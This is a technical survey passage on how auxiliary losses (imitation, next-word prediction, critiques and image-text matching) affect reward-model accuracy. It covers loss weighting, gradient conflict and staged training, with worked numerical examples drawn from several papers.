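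A change that is harmless at one point in an episode may matter at another. Koussios and colleagues point out that picking up an object can look the same from any angle, while putting it down depends on exactly where it goes. Some small changes are also harmful. When Park and colleagues added random noise to the state measurements, their policy did worse than with unaltered measurements.

Training a reward model to ignore a change can also lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench*. They trained text reward models to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, then tested them on original and altered versions of the same comparisons. The alterations included typos and format changes that the models had not trained on.

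| Type of comparison | Standard model, original | Altered | With paraphrase loss, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The gap between original and altered inputs shrank in every category, but so did accuracy on the originals. In the safety category, the model trained with the paraphrase loss was less accurate on both kinds of input, so the smaller gap was not an improvement. Giving up some accuracy for consistency may still be worthwhile when a policy is trained against the reward, because the policy can learn to exploit any sensitivity to wording. In Wu and colleagues' tests, answers produced using the more consistent reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against answers produced using a standard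 one.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, object to letting a designer decide which differences are irrelevant. They show people three robot movements, ask which two are most similar, and use a triplet loss to train an encoder to place those two close together. People may judge two movements similar even if they look different, for example because both keep a mug away from a laptop. In simulation, 1,000 answers produced more accurate rewards than the alternatives tested, but 100 were too few for a robot arm. In a study with ten people, the encoder predicted the relevant features about twice as well as an untrained one. Predictions of preferences improved less than in simulation, partly because participants found it hard to judge similarity when several things changed at once. Each participant answered 100 questions, so the method loses the main advantage of a self-supervised loss,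 which is that it needs no labels.

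## Imitating human actions or text with a policy head

Predicting what a competent person does next teaches an encoder more of what a reward model needs than predicting the next frame does. Next-frame prediction teaches it what an action leads to, but not whether anyone wanted that result. Suppose the instruction is "put the white robot on the bed". A person with empty hands walks to the robot, a person carrying it walks to the bed, and a person who has just put it down there stops. To predict these actions, a network has to represent the goal, the objects and the progress so far, and a reward head needs the same information.

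The policy head predicts the human's action from the same encoder vectors that the reward head uses. In a reward model, it never controls anything. For a model that scores written answers, the equivalent task is predicting the next word of a good answer. Most vision-language models already have a layer for this, so the developer only has to keep it instead of replacing it with a reward head.

### The two losses

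For a recording with actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the behavioural cloning loss is

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a_t \mid v_{\le t}, w)$$

where $v_{\le t}$ stands for the images so far, $w$ for the instruction, and $\pi$ for the probability that the policy head gives to the action the person took. For an answer with words $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a question $x$, which may include an image, the next-word loss is

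$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The total loss is $L_R + \lambda L_{\text{BC}}$ for actions or $L_R + \lambda L_{\text{text}}$ for text.

Here is an invented example. The question is "What is on the bed?", with a photograph. People preferred the answer "A white robot" to "A red robot". The reward head scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.4, so the Bradley-Terry loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. The policy head gives the words of the preferred answer these probabilities:

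| Word | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| white | 0.3 | 1.204 |
| robot | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The average text loss is 0.707. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the total is $0.474 + 0.2 \times 0.707 = 0.615$.

The text loss is largest at "white", so that word trains the encoder most strongly to represent the robot's colour. Some papers sum the word losses instead of averaging them. For a 200-word answer, this makes the text loss 200 times as large, so loss weights from different papers are not comparable.

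### Joint training in text models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest early test, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A verifier is a reward model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 school mathematics problems with human-written solutions, then used it to sample 100 solutions to each problem. They labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained the verifier to predict these labels and, with equal weight, the words of the human solutions. Each batch contained equal amounts of the two kinds of data, so the human solutions appeared 100 times as often as they otherwise would have.

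Cobbe and colleagues tested each verifier by having it pick the best of 100 solutions to each new problem. Verifiers trained with both losses picked correct solutions more often than verifiers trained only to judge. They call this "a strict improvement", but they show it as a curve and give no exact numbers.

Their verifier generates no text when it scores a solution, but it still needs the word-prediction layer, which outputs a number for every entry in the vocabulary. The verifier computes its score by adjusting the number for one reserved entry with two learned parameters, so the text loss and the reward loss share almost the whole network.

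Predicting words may help verifiers partly by reducing overfitting, because it gives the network more to learn than which final answers are correct. Cobbe and colleagues similarly found that verifiers that judged the solution after every word overfitted less than verifiers that judged it once at the end. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, brought the verifiers that judged once up to a similar level. Starting the verifier from the model fine-tuned on human solutions also worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model, so some of the benefit of imitation is available before reward training begins.

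Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, put a preference loss on the policy head. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\tau\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

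Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, and $\tau = 0.1$. If the policy head makes the preferred answer three times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected answer half as likely, the bracket is $\ln 6 = 1.79$. The loss is then 0.608, down from 0.693 at the start. The policy head learns to avoid bad answers as well as to imitate good ones. This loss uses the same comparisons as the reward loss, so it needs no extra data.

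They gave the DPO loss a weight of 0.2 and tested three language models on five preference datasets. The table shows average accuracy. In the DPO-only column, the score comes from the policy's own word probabilities.

| Starting model | Reward loss only | DPO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 69.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 67.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 73.2% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

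Training with both losses beat training with the reward loss alone in 13 of 15 cases. The result for Phi-2 is the most trustworthy, because the Mistral models trained with both losses also had three times the learning rate of those trained with one.

On different datasets of the same general type, the advantage over the reward loss shrank to between 0.9 and 2.3 points. On RewardBench, an outside collection of comparisons, it averaged 1.7, 6.8 and 7.8 points for the three models. The paper reports 8.35 for Phi-2, but that is the sum of the five differences; their average is 1.7. The two larger averages depend heavily on three training runs with gains of 20 to 33 points.

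The reward models also had to choose among answers sampled from a single language model, which are harder to tell apart. Given four answers, the Phi-2 reward model trained with the DPO loss picked the one that GPT-4 Turbo ranked best 33.8% of the time, compared with 27.4% without that loss and 25% by chance.

Liu and colleagues describe the policy loss as a regulariser that keeps the encoder's vectors from degrading. They also report that it made the model overfit sooner, even at a weight of 0.1, so they had to stop training early. These two statements are hard to reconcile if "regulariser" has its usual meaning, something that reduces overfitting. The policy head is not used for scoring, so a developer can delete it after training.

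Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, dropped the separate reward head altogether. After each solution they ask the language model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. The model trains on the right answers to this question and, with weight $\lambda$, on writing correct solutions:

$$L = L_{\text{text}}(\text{verdicts}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{text}}(\text{correct solutions})$$

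Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives a clean ablation. Training the model on correct solutions helped it choose better solutions on every task tested, but too much of this data made it worse at verification. The model still uses its word-prediction layer to produce the score, but it doesn't need to write a solution to judge one.

This simple version did about as well as an ordinary verifier with a score output, or slightly better, so expressing the score as a word made little difference by itself. *VL-GenRM* (2025) applies the same idea to answers about images and trains with the next-word loss alone.

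### Writing a critique before scoring

A model that can write can also explain what is wrong with an answer before scoring it. Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of their verifier to do this. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, but the solution counted only $10 for both. The ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the version that wrote out its checks identified the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

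Such a model has an extra training target and does far more computation for each score than an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues usually averaged the verdicts of 32 critiques. On competition problems harder than any in training, their verifier needed only five candidate solutions to match an ordinary verifier choosing among 32. That is 6.4 times fewer solutions, but at 32 critiques each, it required 160 critiques. *RM-R1* (2025), which trains text reward models to reason before judging, likewise reports higher accuracy as the limit on reasoning rises from 512 to 8,192 tokens. An accuracy gain from critiques is therefore evidence for the loss only if the experiment controls for this computation.

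*MM-RLHF* (2025) has this problem. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model for answers about images and video has a critique head and a scoring head, and the training loss is the unweighted sum of the critique loss and the Bradley-Terry loss. During training, the scoring head receives a critique based on a human annotator's remarks. Afterwards it receives one that the model has written. The ablation used 170 pairs of answers:

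| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 75% | 50% |
| Short human critiques as the target | 79% | 57% |
| Human critiques expanded by GPT-4o | 85% | 67% |
| The same model, given human critiques when scoring | 93% | 87% |

Removing the critique task takes away both the training loss and the critique that the scoring head uses, so the gain from 75% to 85% could come from either. The last row shows that the model depends heavily on the quality of the critique, but the test is unfair because a human critique often reveals which answer the annotator preferred. The test set also has only about 50 questions, so the rise from 50% to 67% amounts to roughly eight questions.

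A larger comparison found that critiques lowered accuracy. *BaseReward* (2025) trained several designs on the same set of about 200,000 comparisons, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the default starting model. With a plain reward head, accuracy was 64.5% on Multimodal RewardBench and 75.6% on VL-RewardBench, two collections of comparisons between answers about images. The *MM-RLHF* design, trained on critiques from GPT-4o instead of people, scored 63.9% and 62.8%. *BaseReward* attributes the drop to the quality of those critiques. Human critiques are slow to collect, however. In *MM-RLHF*, annotating one question with long answers took more than eight minutes on average.

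The same comparison included R1-Reward, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before choosing. It scored 82.2% and 71.4%, much better than the plain head on one collection and worse on the other. Most of its lead came from the coding and safety categories.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) supervises critiques directly by rewarding a model for writing critiques similar to human ones. Its similarity measure was right only about 86% of the time, and the paper attributes unstable training and weaker results to these errors.

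### An ablation without the extra computation

The experiment that best isolates the loss is by Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*. Their reward model judges whether an edited image follows an instruction. It trains on 200,000 examples to rank edits as people did and to write a critique of each edit, using the loss

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

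where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that allows for uncertainty in each score. When the model scores an edit it writes nothing, so the text head adds no computation.

GPT-5 wrote the critiques. It received the images, the instruction and the dataset's score out of four for each edit, then explained the score region by region. Yang and colleagues compared these critiques with other kinds of text, keeping the images, preference labels and architecture the same. The two columns show accuracy on two collections of comparisons between edited images.

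| Text the model learned to write | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Neutral captions of the two images | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques shuffled between examples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques written to explain the score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

The full method gained 5.9 points on the first collection and 4.1 on the second. Since no model in the table writes text when scoring, the critique loss must have improved the encoder or the way the reward head uses it. An image editor trained on the resulting reward improved by 1.00 points on a ten-point quality scale, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the reward from the model without text.

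Part of the gain may come from GPT-5's knowledge, because the critiques contain information that the preference labels lack, such as which region of the image is wrong. But the model was not simply copying a better judge, because GPT-5 itself scored 75.5% on EditReward-Bench, below the model trained without any text. Captions alone, which don't evaluate the edit, produced about half of the gain.

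This suggests training a reward model on critiques but not having it write them when scoring, which matters when a policy needs millions of scores. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) also shows that a model can do well without written critiques. Its 4-billion-parameter model scores several answers in one pass. Among the open models tested, it had the highest average across six collections, ahead of larger models that write before judging, but the models also differed in training data and architecture.

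For robots, *Large Reward Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach. One of its models compares two frames from an attempt, writes a short description of what has physically changed, and then outputs +1, −1 or 0. The description is meant to make the reward depend on what happened to the objects instead of on superficial changes in the image, but the robot has to wait for the model to write it.

### Good behaviour says little about failure

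Imitation gives a reward model few examples of failure, because people who follow instructions usually succeed. The cloning loss in DeepMind's 2022 reward model used recordings of two people working together, which mostly show desirable behaviour. If nobody in the recordings drops the white robot behind the bed, the cloning loss never trains the encoder on that scene. Sun and van der Schaar describe the same limit for policies, since a policy that learns only from fixed recordings cannot explore behaviour the recordings leave out.

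The usual reply is that the reward labels cover the failures. The DeepMind team collected labels on episodes with its agents, including some in which a second person took over when the agent was failing. The cloning loss only has to help the encoder represent robots, beds and progress, and the reward head can learn from the labels which situations are bad.

Zhang and colleagues' ablation supports this reply, since training on correct solutions alone made their model better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. But incorrect solutions use much the same words and calculations as correct ones, so training on one helps with the other. A robot's failures can look unlike anything in the human recordings, and the benefit may then be smaller.

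A critique loss avoids much of the problem because its targets include descriptions of what went wrong. The DPO loss in *HAF-RM* also trains on rejected answers. A developer of a robot reward model could have people write a sentence about each failed attempt, but part of the appeal of imitation is that it needs no new annotation.

### Typical behaviour and good behaviour

A policy head also measures how typical an action or answer is, which could affect the reward through the shared encoder. The reward model could then score an agent too low for following an instruction in an unusual way, such as using a chair to push a ball to the right place, and too high for failing in a humanlike way, such as walking confidently to the wrong bed.

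Liu and colleagues found some evidence of such leakage. They compared answers written by their reward model's own policy head with answers of similar quality from a separately trained model. Their reward model almost always favoured its own policy head's answers more than an independent reward model did. This bias towards one style could become a serious problem if developers later train a policy that starts from the same network.

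Using the policy head's probabilities as the reward is even riskier. In the *HAF-RM* experiments, models trained with DPO alone did reasonably well on familiar data. On unfamiliar chat replies from RewardBench, their accuracy fell below 50% in six of nine tests, and to about 14% in one of them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models scoring answers in their own style higher. When models were trained with both losses and the score came from the reward head, accuracy in the same nine tests was between 80% and 95%. A separate reward head therefore helps keep typicality out of the score, though some bias remains.

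The reverse problem occurs when a model learns to recognise human writing and scores it as better. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a reward head to score human captions above a model's captions of the same images. It chose the better answer only 36% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. Among several captions, it favoured those that mentioned more objects missing from the image. They used a preference loss rather than an imitation loss, but the result shows the risk of using human authorship as a proxy for quality.

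A developer can check for the problem by collecting pairs in which the better answer is less likely under the policy head. If adding the policy loss lowers accuracy on those pairs but raises it on other pairs, the reward has shifted towards typical answers.

### Does the loss only protect pretrained features?

The most serious objection is that the gain may come only from preserving what the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning a vision-language model on a limited number of comparisons can damage that knowledge, and continuing to predict words, as the model did in pretraining, may limit the damage. If that is the only benefit, a developer could get it with less compute by freezing most of the network or by training small adapters, which add new weights and leave the original ones unchanged.

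Some developers rely on the pretrained features. *ViLBench* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter reward model to score steps in visual reasoning without a text loss, arguing that pretraining has already aligned images with language. *Large Reward Models* freezes most of its network and trains adapters, and in one of its models it also trains the vision encoder.

Li, Fan and colleagues froze the whole network and trained only a linear head. The training pairs were web captions and the same captions with an error added, often a single changed fact, such as a red fence becoming blue. With a 32-billion-parameter network, this head scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench. The head needed input from a layer well below the top. In a 4-billion-parameter model, using the better layer instead of the last one, where reward heads normally go, added 5.8 points. So the pretrained network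 may contain much of what a reward model needs in layers below the one that reward heads usually read from.

The frozen head matched full fine-tuning on the altered captions, but with 15,000 ordinary preference pairs, unfreezing the network raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench by 11 points, to 61.3%. People's preferences between real answers depend on more than a changed fact, and the encoder apparently has to adapt to them.

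The *HAF-RM* results also count against the objection. Liu and colleagues trained both Mistral models with adapters, and adding the policy loss still raised average accuracy by 4.8 and 3.4 points, close to the 4.6-point gain for the fully trained Phi-2. If the loss only protected pretrained features, adapters should have removed more of its benefit. The difference in learning rates weakens this argument, and the policy loss was DPO, which teaches preferences as well as language.

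Yang and colleagues' controls support the same conclusion, though less firmly than they appear to. Shuffled critiques lowered accuracy by 10.9 points, so predicting just any text is not enough. But they are not a fair test of preservation, because a shuffled critique describes errors in the wrong image, which harms the model by training it to ignore the image. Comparing captions with critiques is more informative. Both describe the right images, but critiques added a further 2.8 points, which preservation alone does not easily explain. Preservation could still explain the half of the gain that captions also produced.

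A direct test would be to train the same reward model both in full and with adapters, and to run each version with a text loss on critiques, with one on ordinary text unrelated to the comparisons, and with none. If unrelated text helped the fully trained model as much as critiques did, and neither helped the model with adapters, then the text loss would be helping by preserving what the model learned in pretraining, and adapters would do the same with less compute.

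## Combining the losses in one training run

A developer who combines several of these losses has to decide how much weight each one gets, which data it uses, where its head attaches and when to stop training. DeepMind's 2022 reward model for household tasks in a simulated 3D house is a useful example because it combined human judgements, imitation and image-text matching in a single run. The recipe in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has four steps.

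1. Train an agent on recordings of two people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The losses are behavioural cloning and image-text matching.
2. Record people giving instructions to this agent. Annotators mark moments of progress and moments of error in these recordings, and in some recordings of two people.
3. Copy the agent's weights into the reward model, keep its policy heads, and add a reward head with a single output.
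4. Train the whole network on the marks, on behavioural cloning and on matching, with some instructions and replies swapped to create artificial failures.

The three losses have equal weight:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{marks}} + L_{\text{BC}} + L_{\text{match}}$$

### From marks to preferences

The team gave its annotators examples of what to mark. For the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf should each get a positive mark. Picking up something else, entering a different room or knocking things over should get a negative one. Annotators also marked each reply, and a relevant question, such as whether the person meant the white ball or the red one, counted as positive.

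The loss that uses these marks is called inter-temporal Bradley-Terry, because the two items in each comparison are moments in the same episode. Let $U_t$ be the reward head's estimate of how well things are going, given everything up to time $t$. The appendix gives the procedure as pseudocode (Algorithm 1), which goes through all pairs of moments $t_1 < t_2$ in an episode and picks the loss according to the marks between them:

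| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln\sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})$ |
| Only negative | $-\ln\sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2})$ |
| None | $C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2$ |
| Both kinds | No loss |

An invented episode has five moments, numbered 0 to 4. The agent picks up the duck between moments 1 and 2, which earns a positive mark, and drops it between moments 3 and 4, which earns a negative one. The estimates for the five moments, in order, are 0.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Of the ten pairs, four have only the positive mark between them, two have only the negative mark, two have no mark and two have both. The pair (1, 2) has a difference of 0.8 in the right direction and a loss of 0.371. The pair (3, 4) has a loss of 0.474. Nothing happened between moments 2 and 3, but the estimate fell by 0.1, so that pair has a loss of $0.01\,C$.

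The penalty on unmarked pairs appears only in the appendix, which gives no value for $C$. It discourages the estimate $U$ from changing where annotators marked nothing, which matters because the policy's reward is the change in $U$ from one step to the next. Suppose $U$ rises by 0.5 while the agent stands still and by another 0.5 when it picks up the duck. Every pair that straddles the positive mark is in the right order, and the early rise even lowers the loss on some of them by widening the gap. But the policy would earn half its reward for standing still.

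If $C$ is too high, the penalty would train the model to give no reward for progress that annotators didn't mark. Walking across the house towards the duck is progress, for example, but annotators click on single moments, so most of the walk has no mark. The policy would then have to learn to get from one marked event to the next without any reward in between.

The loss also trains the model mainly on moments close together. Suppose an episode has the average number of marks, 14, evenly spaced and each equally likely to be positive or negative. Then about 70% of all pairs of moments have both kinds of mark between them and drop out. About 23% provide a preference, and 7% enter the penalty. Real marks are not random, so the true shares will differ, but comparisons across long stretches will often be missing. The team warned that its method might struggle with long-term preferences. An agent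 might avoid an action that annotators usually mark as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

### The missing ablation

The team wrote that the reward model "benefited" from behavioural cloning and from matching, but it published no ablation of either. It reported no accuracy for a reward model trained on the marks alone, and no results for a policy trained on such a model. The size of the benefit is therefore unknown, and one of the two losses could have provided all of it. Agents trained on the finished reward did improve, but that result reflects the combined effect of the whole training method.

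The reward model started from the weights of the cloned agent, which had already trained on both auxiliary losses. The encoder could therefore recognise ducks and follow instructions before the reward model trained on any marks. Removing the losses from the last step would measure only the value of continuing them, perhaps as protection against forgetting. To measure their full value, the team would also have needed to train a reward model from random weights without the losses.

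The team published one informative comparison, between the inter-temporal reward model and an autoregressive one. The autoregressive model predicts at each time step whether the annotator made a positive mark, a negative mark or none, given the earlier marks. During policy training, the model samples one of these answers, and the policy receives a reward of 1, −1 or 0. Both models had the same auxiliary losses, starting weights and swapped examples. Agents trained with the autoregressive model did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than agents trained with the inter-temporal model.

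So the auxiliary losses did not make up for a weaker reward objective. The team described these experiments as preliminary and did not explain the gap. One likely cause is that an episode has only about 14 marks in five minutes, so the right prediction at almost every time step is "none", and a prediction half a second early counts as wrong. By contrast, the inter-temporal loss uses the same mark in many pairs, most of which are unaffected if the mark is slightly early or late. Sampling the reward also adds noise. Because both models had the auxiliary losses, we can't tell from this comparison whether the losses helped either one.

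### Equal weights in 2022, one hundredth in 2020

DeepMind's earlier discriminator, whose score rewarded a policy for behaving like a person, used very different weights. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, its loss is

$$L = L_{\text{match}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{GAIL}}$$

where $L_{\text{GAIL}}$ trains the network to tell human behaviour from the agent's. This is the loss that produces the reward, and it has a hundredth of the weight of the auxiliary loss. As described earlier, the group relied mainly on matching to train the encoder.

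The discriminator's final layers received only $L_{\text{GAIL}}$, so they could learn at nearly full speed despite that loss's weight of 0.01. Both systems used Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If a part of the network receives only one loss, multiplying that loss by 0.01 shrinks both the gradient and the running average, so the step stays about the same size. Gama and Grassi (2025) mention this effect in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, a comparison of methods for training one network on several tasks. The small weight mattered in the shared encoder, where the two gradients add up before Adam rescales them.

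The difference between the two systems makes sense given their labels. A model can easily predict "human or agent" from irrelevant cues, so the 2020 group had reason to keep that label from shaping the encoder. The 2022 marks recorded what people thought of the behaviour, so there was good reason to train the encoder on them. However, neither paper compares different loss weights for these models, so neither choice has published evidence behind it.

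"Equal weights" is also ambiguous, because behavioural cloning is itself a sum of losses for movements and words. In the 2022 agent, the loss for words had a weight of 5 and the loss for movements a weight of 1, but the team did not specify whether the reward model kept this ratio. In the 2020 policy, the weights were 50 for words, 20 for the loss about objects in view, and 1 each for movements and matching.

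How often a loss has a target to predict also matters. In the 2020 recordings, the policy had movements to predict at many time steps but words at only about six steps in 2,000, even after the group had spread each message over several steps. With plain imitation, the agent's language stayed very poor however long it trained. The group suspected, but did not fully test, that the steady gradients from movements dominated both the shared weights and Adam's running averages. To address this, it added the matching loss and the loss about objects in view, which provide a gradient at every time step. A reward model with few human labels and a dense auxiliary loss could have the same trouble learning from the labels.

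### How two gradients conflict

Suppose an encoder has only two weights. At some point in training, the reward loss has the gradient $g_R = (1, 0)$, with length 1, and the matching loss has the gradient $g_A = (-3, 4)$, with length 5. The gradients' dot product is −3, so the two losses conflict.

With equal weights, the sum is $(-2, 4)$. Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) state in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* that a small descent step using the summed gradient raises a loss if that loss's own gradient has a negative dot product with the sum. Here $g_R \cdot (-2, 4) = -2$, so the reward loss goes up. Two gradients can conflict without raising either loss. If the matching gradient were a fifth as long, it would still conflict with $g_R$, but the dot product of $g_R$ with the new sum would be positive and both losses would fall.

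The table shows approximate changes in each loss for a plain gradient step of size 0.01.

| Update | Direction | Reward loss | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient alone | (1, 0) | −0.010 | +0.030 |
| Equal weights | (−2, 4) | +0.020 | −0.220 |
| Matching weight of 0.2 | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.004 | −0.020 |
| Both gradients projected | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.006 | −0.160 |
| Only the matching gradient projected | (1, 4) | −0.010 | −0.130 |

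The matching weight of 0.2 makes the two gradients equally long, which is the idea behind gradient-norm balancing. GradNorm, the best-known method of this kind, adjusts the weights automatically during training. According to *MAdam* (2026), it uses a separate optimisation step to move each loss's gradient length towards a target that depends on how fast that loss is falling compared with the others.

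Gradient projection changes directions instead of weights. When two gradients have a negative dot product, the PCGrad method removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_R' = g_R - \frac{g_R \cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A \rVert^2}\, g_A = (0.64,\ 0.48), \qquad g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\, g_R = (0,\ 4)$$

The sum of these, $(0.64, 4.48)$, lowers both losses. But the matching loss still mostly determines the step's direction, because projection removes the conflict between the gradients but not their difference in length.

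For a reward model, it can make sense to project only the auxiliary gradient, as in the last row. Nobody uses the matching head's output after training, so it doesn't matter if its loss falls more slowly. With a small enough step, the projected gradient cannot slow the fit to the reward labels. But protecting that fit may be a mistake if the labels are noisy or the model is learning a shortcut from them, since the developer may have added the auxiliary loss to counter these problems. Khosrowshahli and colleagues make the similar but more general point that reducing conflict during training may not improve results on new data.

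In real training, each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradients, and Adam rescales the step after the gradients are combined, so the actual step may not have the properties in the table.

### Do balancing methods beat a fixed weight?

Gama and Grassi compared equal weights, fixed weights and specialised balancing methods on three problems. The figures are average percentage changes relative to training a separate network for each task, so higher is better.

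| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best balancing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one handwritten digit and reconstruct another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Good fixed weights came close to the best balancing method every time, and equal weights did much worse. PCGrad, a gradient projection method, scored −8.2% on the digit problem, only slightly better than equal weights, so Gama and Grassi did not pursue it further. They did not test GradNorm.

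Gama and Grassi obtained the fixed weights by running a balancing method and averaging the weights it converged to, so using fixed weights did not save computation in this study. On the molecule problem, new networks trained with weights from a run at one learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) raises the usual objection to fixed weights, that finding good ones takes several training runs, and proposes a way to find them in one.

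Whether balancing methods are worthwhile seems to depend on how much the losses conflict. Gama and Grassi measured the cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the average of all the gradients. It was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights did as well as the balancing methods. For two gradients of the same length, that corresponds to a right angle, where neither loss helps or hurts the other. The similarity was about 0.45 on the harder street-scene tasks and about 0.3 on the molecules. A developer can measure this on a few hundred batches before deciding whether to try anything more complicated than equal weights.

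Khosrowshahli and colleagues found more mixed results in image classification, cell segmentation, image generation and molecule design. One projection method improved an image model with five objectives but worsened the version with three. In image classification, most of the improvement came from giving every class equal weight, which needs no balancing method. The balancing methods increased training time by 2% to 64%. The researchers advise tuning a fixed-weight baseline first, and they did not show that the balancing methods beat the best possible fixed weights.

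None of these experiments trained a reward model, and Gama and Grassi, who wanted every task to do well, explicitly left out auxiliary tasks. Choosing weights is easier for a reward model because only one of its outputs matters. The developer can train models with different weights on the matching loss, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and keep the one whose reward head is most accurate on held-out comparisons. The run with a weight of 0 is also the ablation that the 2022 team did not publish. With three auxiliary losses, the same search would take 64 runs, which would make a balancing method more attractive.

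### Data, heads and stopping

The losses in a combined run can use different recordings. In the 2022 reward model, the marks covered the agent's behaviour as well as people's, but behavioural cloning used only the recordings of two people working together. Cloning the agent's actions would have trained the network to predict the agent's mistakes as if they were good behaviour. The reward model also used the agent's matching loss, which had been computed on the same human recordings as cloning.

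Neither auxiliary loss trains the encoder on the agent's failures. Adding a loss that needs no judgement of quality, such as next-frame prediction, can correct this.

A head trains only the layers below the point where it attaches. In the 2022 model, the reward head and the policy heads sit on top of the LSTM memory, so cloning can train the memory to keep track of what the agent has already done. Matching can't do this because it attaches below the memory. Similarly, the part of the 2020 discriminator that compares moments over time learned only from the human-or-agent loss. So if the reward depends on a sequence of events, such as picking up a duck before moving to the shelf, at least one auxiliary loss should attach above the part of the network that tracks that sequence.

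Attaching a head higher in the network also makes interference more likely, because more layers are trained on both losses. The 2022 reward head took the same input vector as the policy heads, so only its own small layers could separate how well things were going from what a person would do next.

The losses also stop improving at different times. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, which describes the agent the 2022 work built on, the loss for predicting movements was still flat on held-out recordings when the losses for words and for matching had clearly begun to rise. The total loss doesn't show this difference, and its lowest point depends on how the losses are weighted. As described earlier, agents saved at that point did worse with people than agents trained for longer. The 2020 group instead chose when to stop training based on the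 agents' scores on scripted tasks.

The natural measure for a reward model is the reward head's accuracy on held-out judgements, preferably of agents that produced none of the training data. A rising auxiliary loss alone is a poor reason to stop training, but it isn't harmless, since Liu and colleagues found that their policy loss made the reward model overfit sooner. If reward accuracy falls as the matching loss starts to rise, the developer can continue from an earlier checkpoint with a lower weight on that loss.

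### Training in stages

The network can also be trained on the extra objective first, in a separate stage, with only the reward loss in the final stage. This avoids conflict between gradients and leaves no weight to tune, and one pretrained network can be the starting point for many reward models. But nothing in the final stage stops the network from forgetting what it learned. DeepMind's 2022 recipe started from a cloned agent and kept the cloning objective alongside the reward loss. REED, the next-state prediction method described earlier, alternates between training on the extra objective and training on the reward loss.

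*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced preference-model pretraining for text, a stage between language pretraining and training on human preferences. This stage trains the model on large numbers of comparisons from public websites, such as pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes. The model then needed fewer human comparisons to reach a given accuracy. The added stage uses the same kind of loss as the final one, so it also trains the reward head, which a matching or cloning loss does not.

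Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed human judgement from the middle stage altogether. In their method, POLAR, a policy is a language model that writes text. For each prompt, one model writes two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a different model writes a third, $B$. The reward model takes two continuations at a time and learns to give a higher score to the pair with the same author:

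$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\ln\sigma\big(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B)\big)$$

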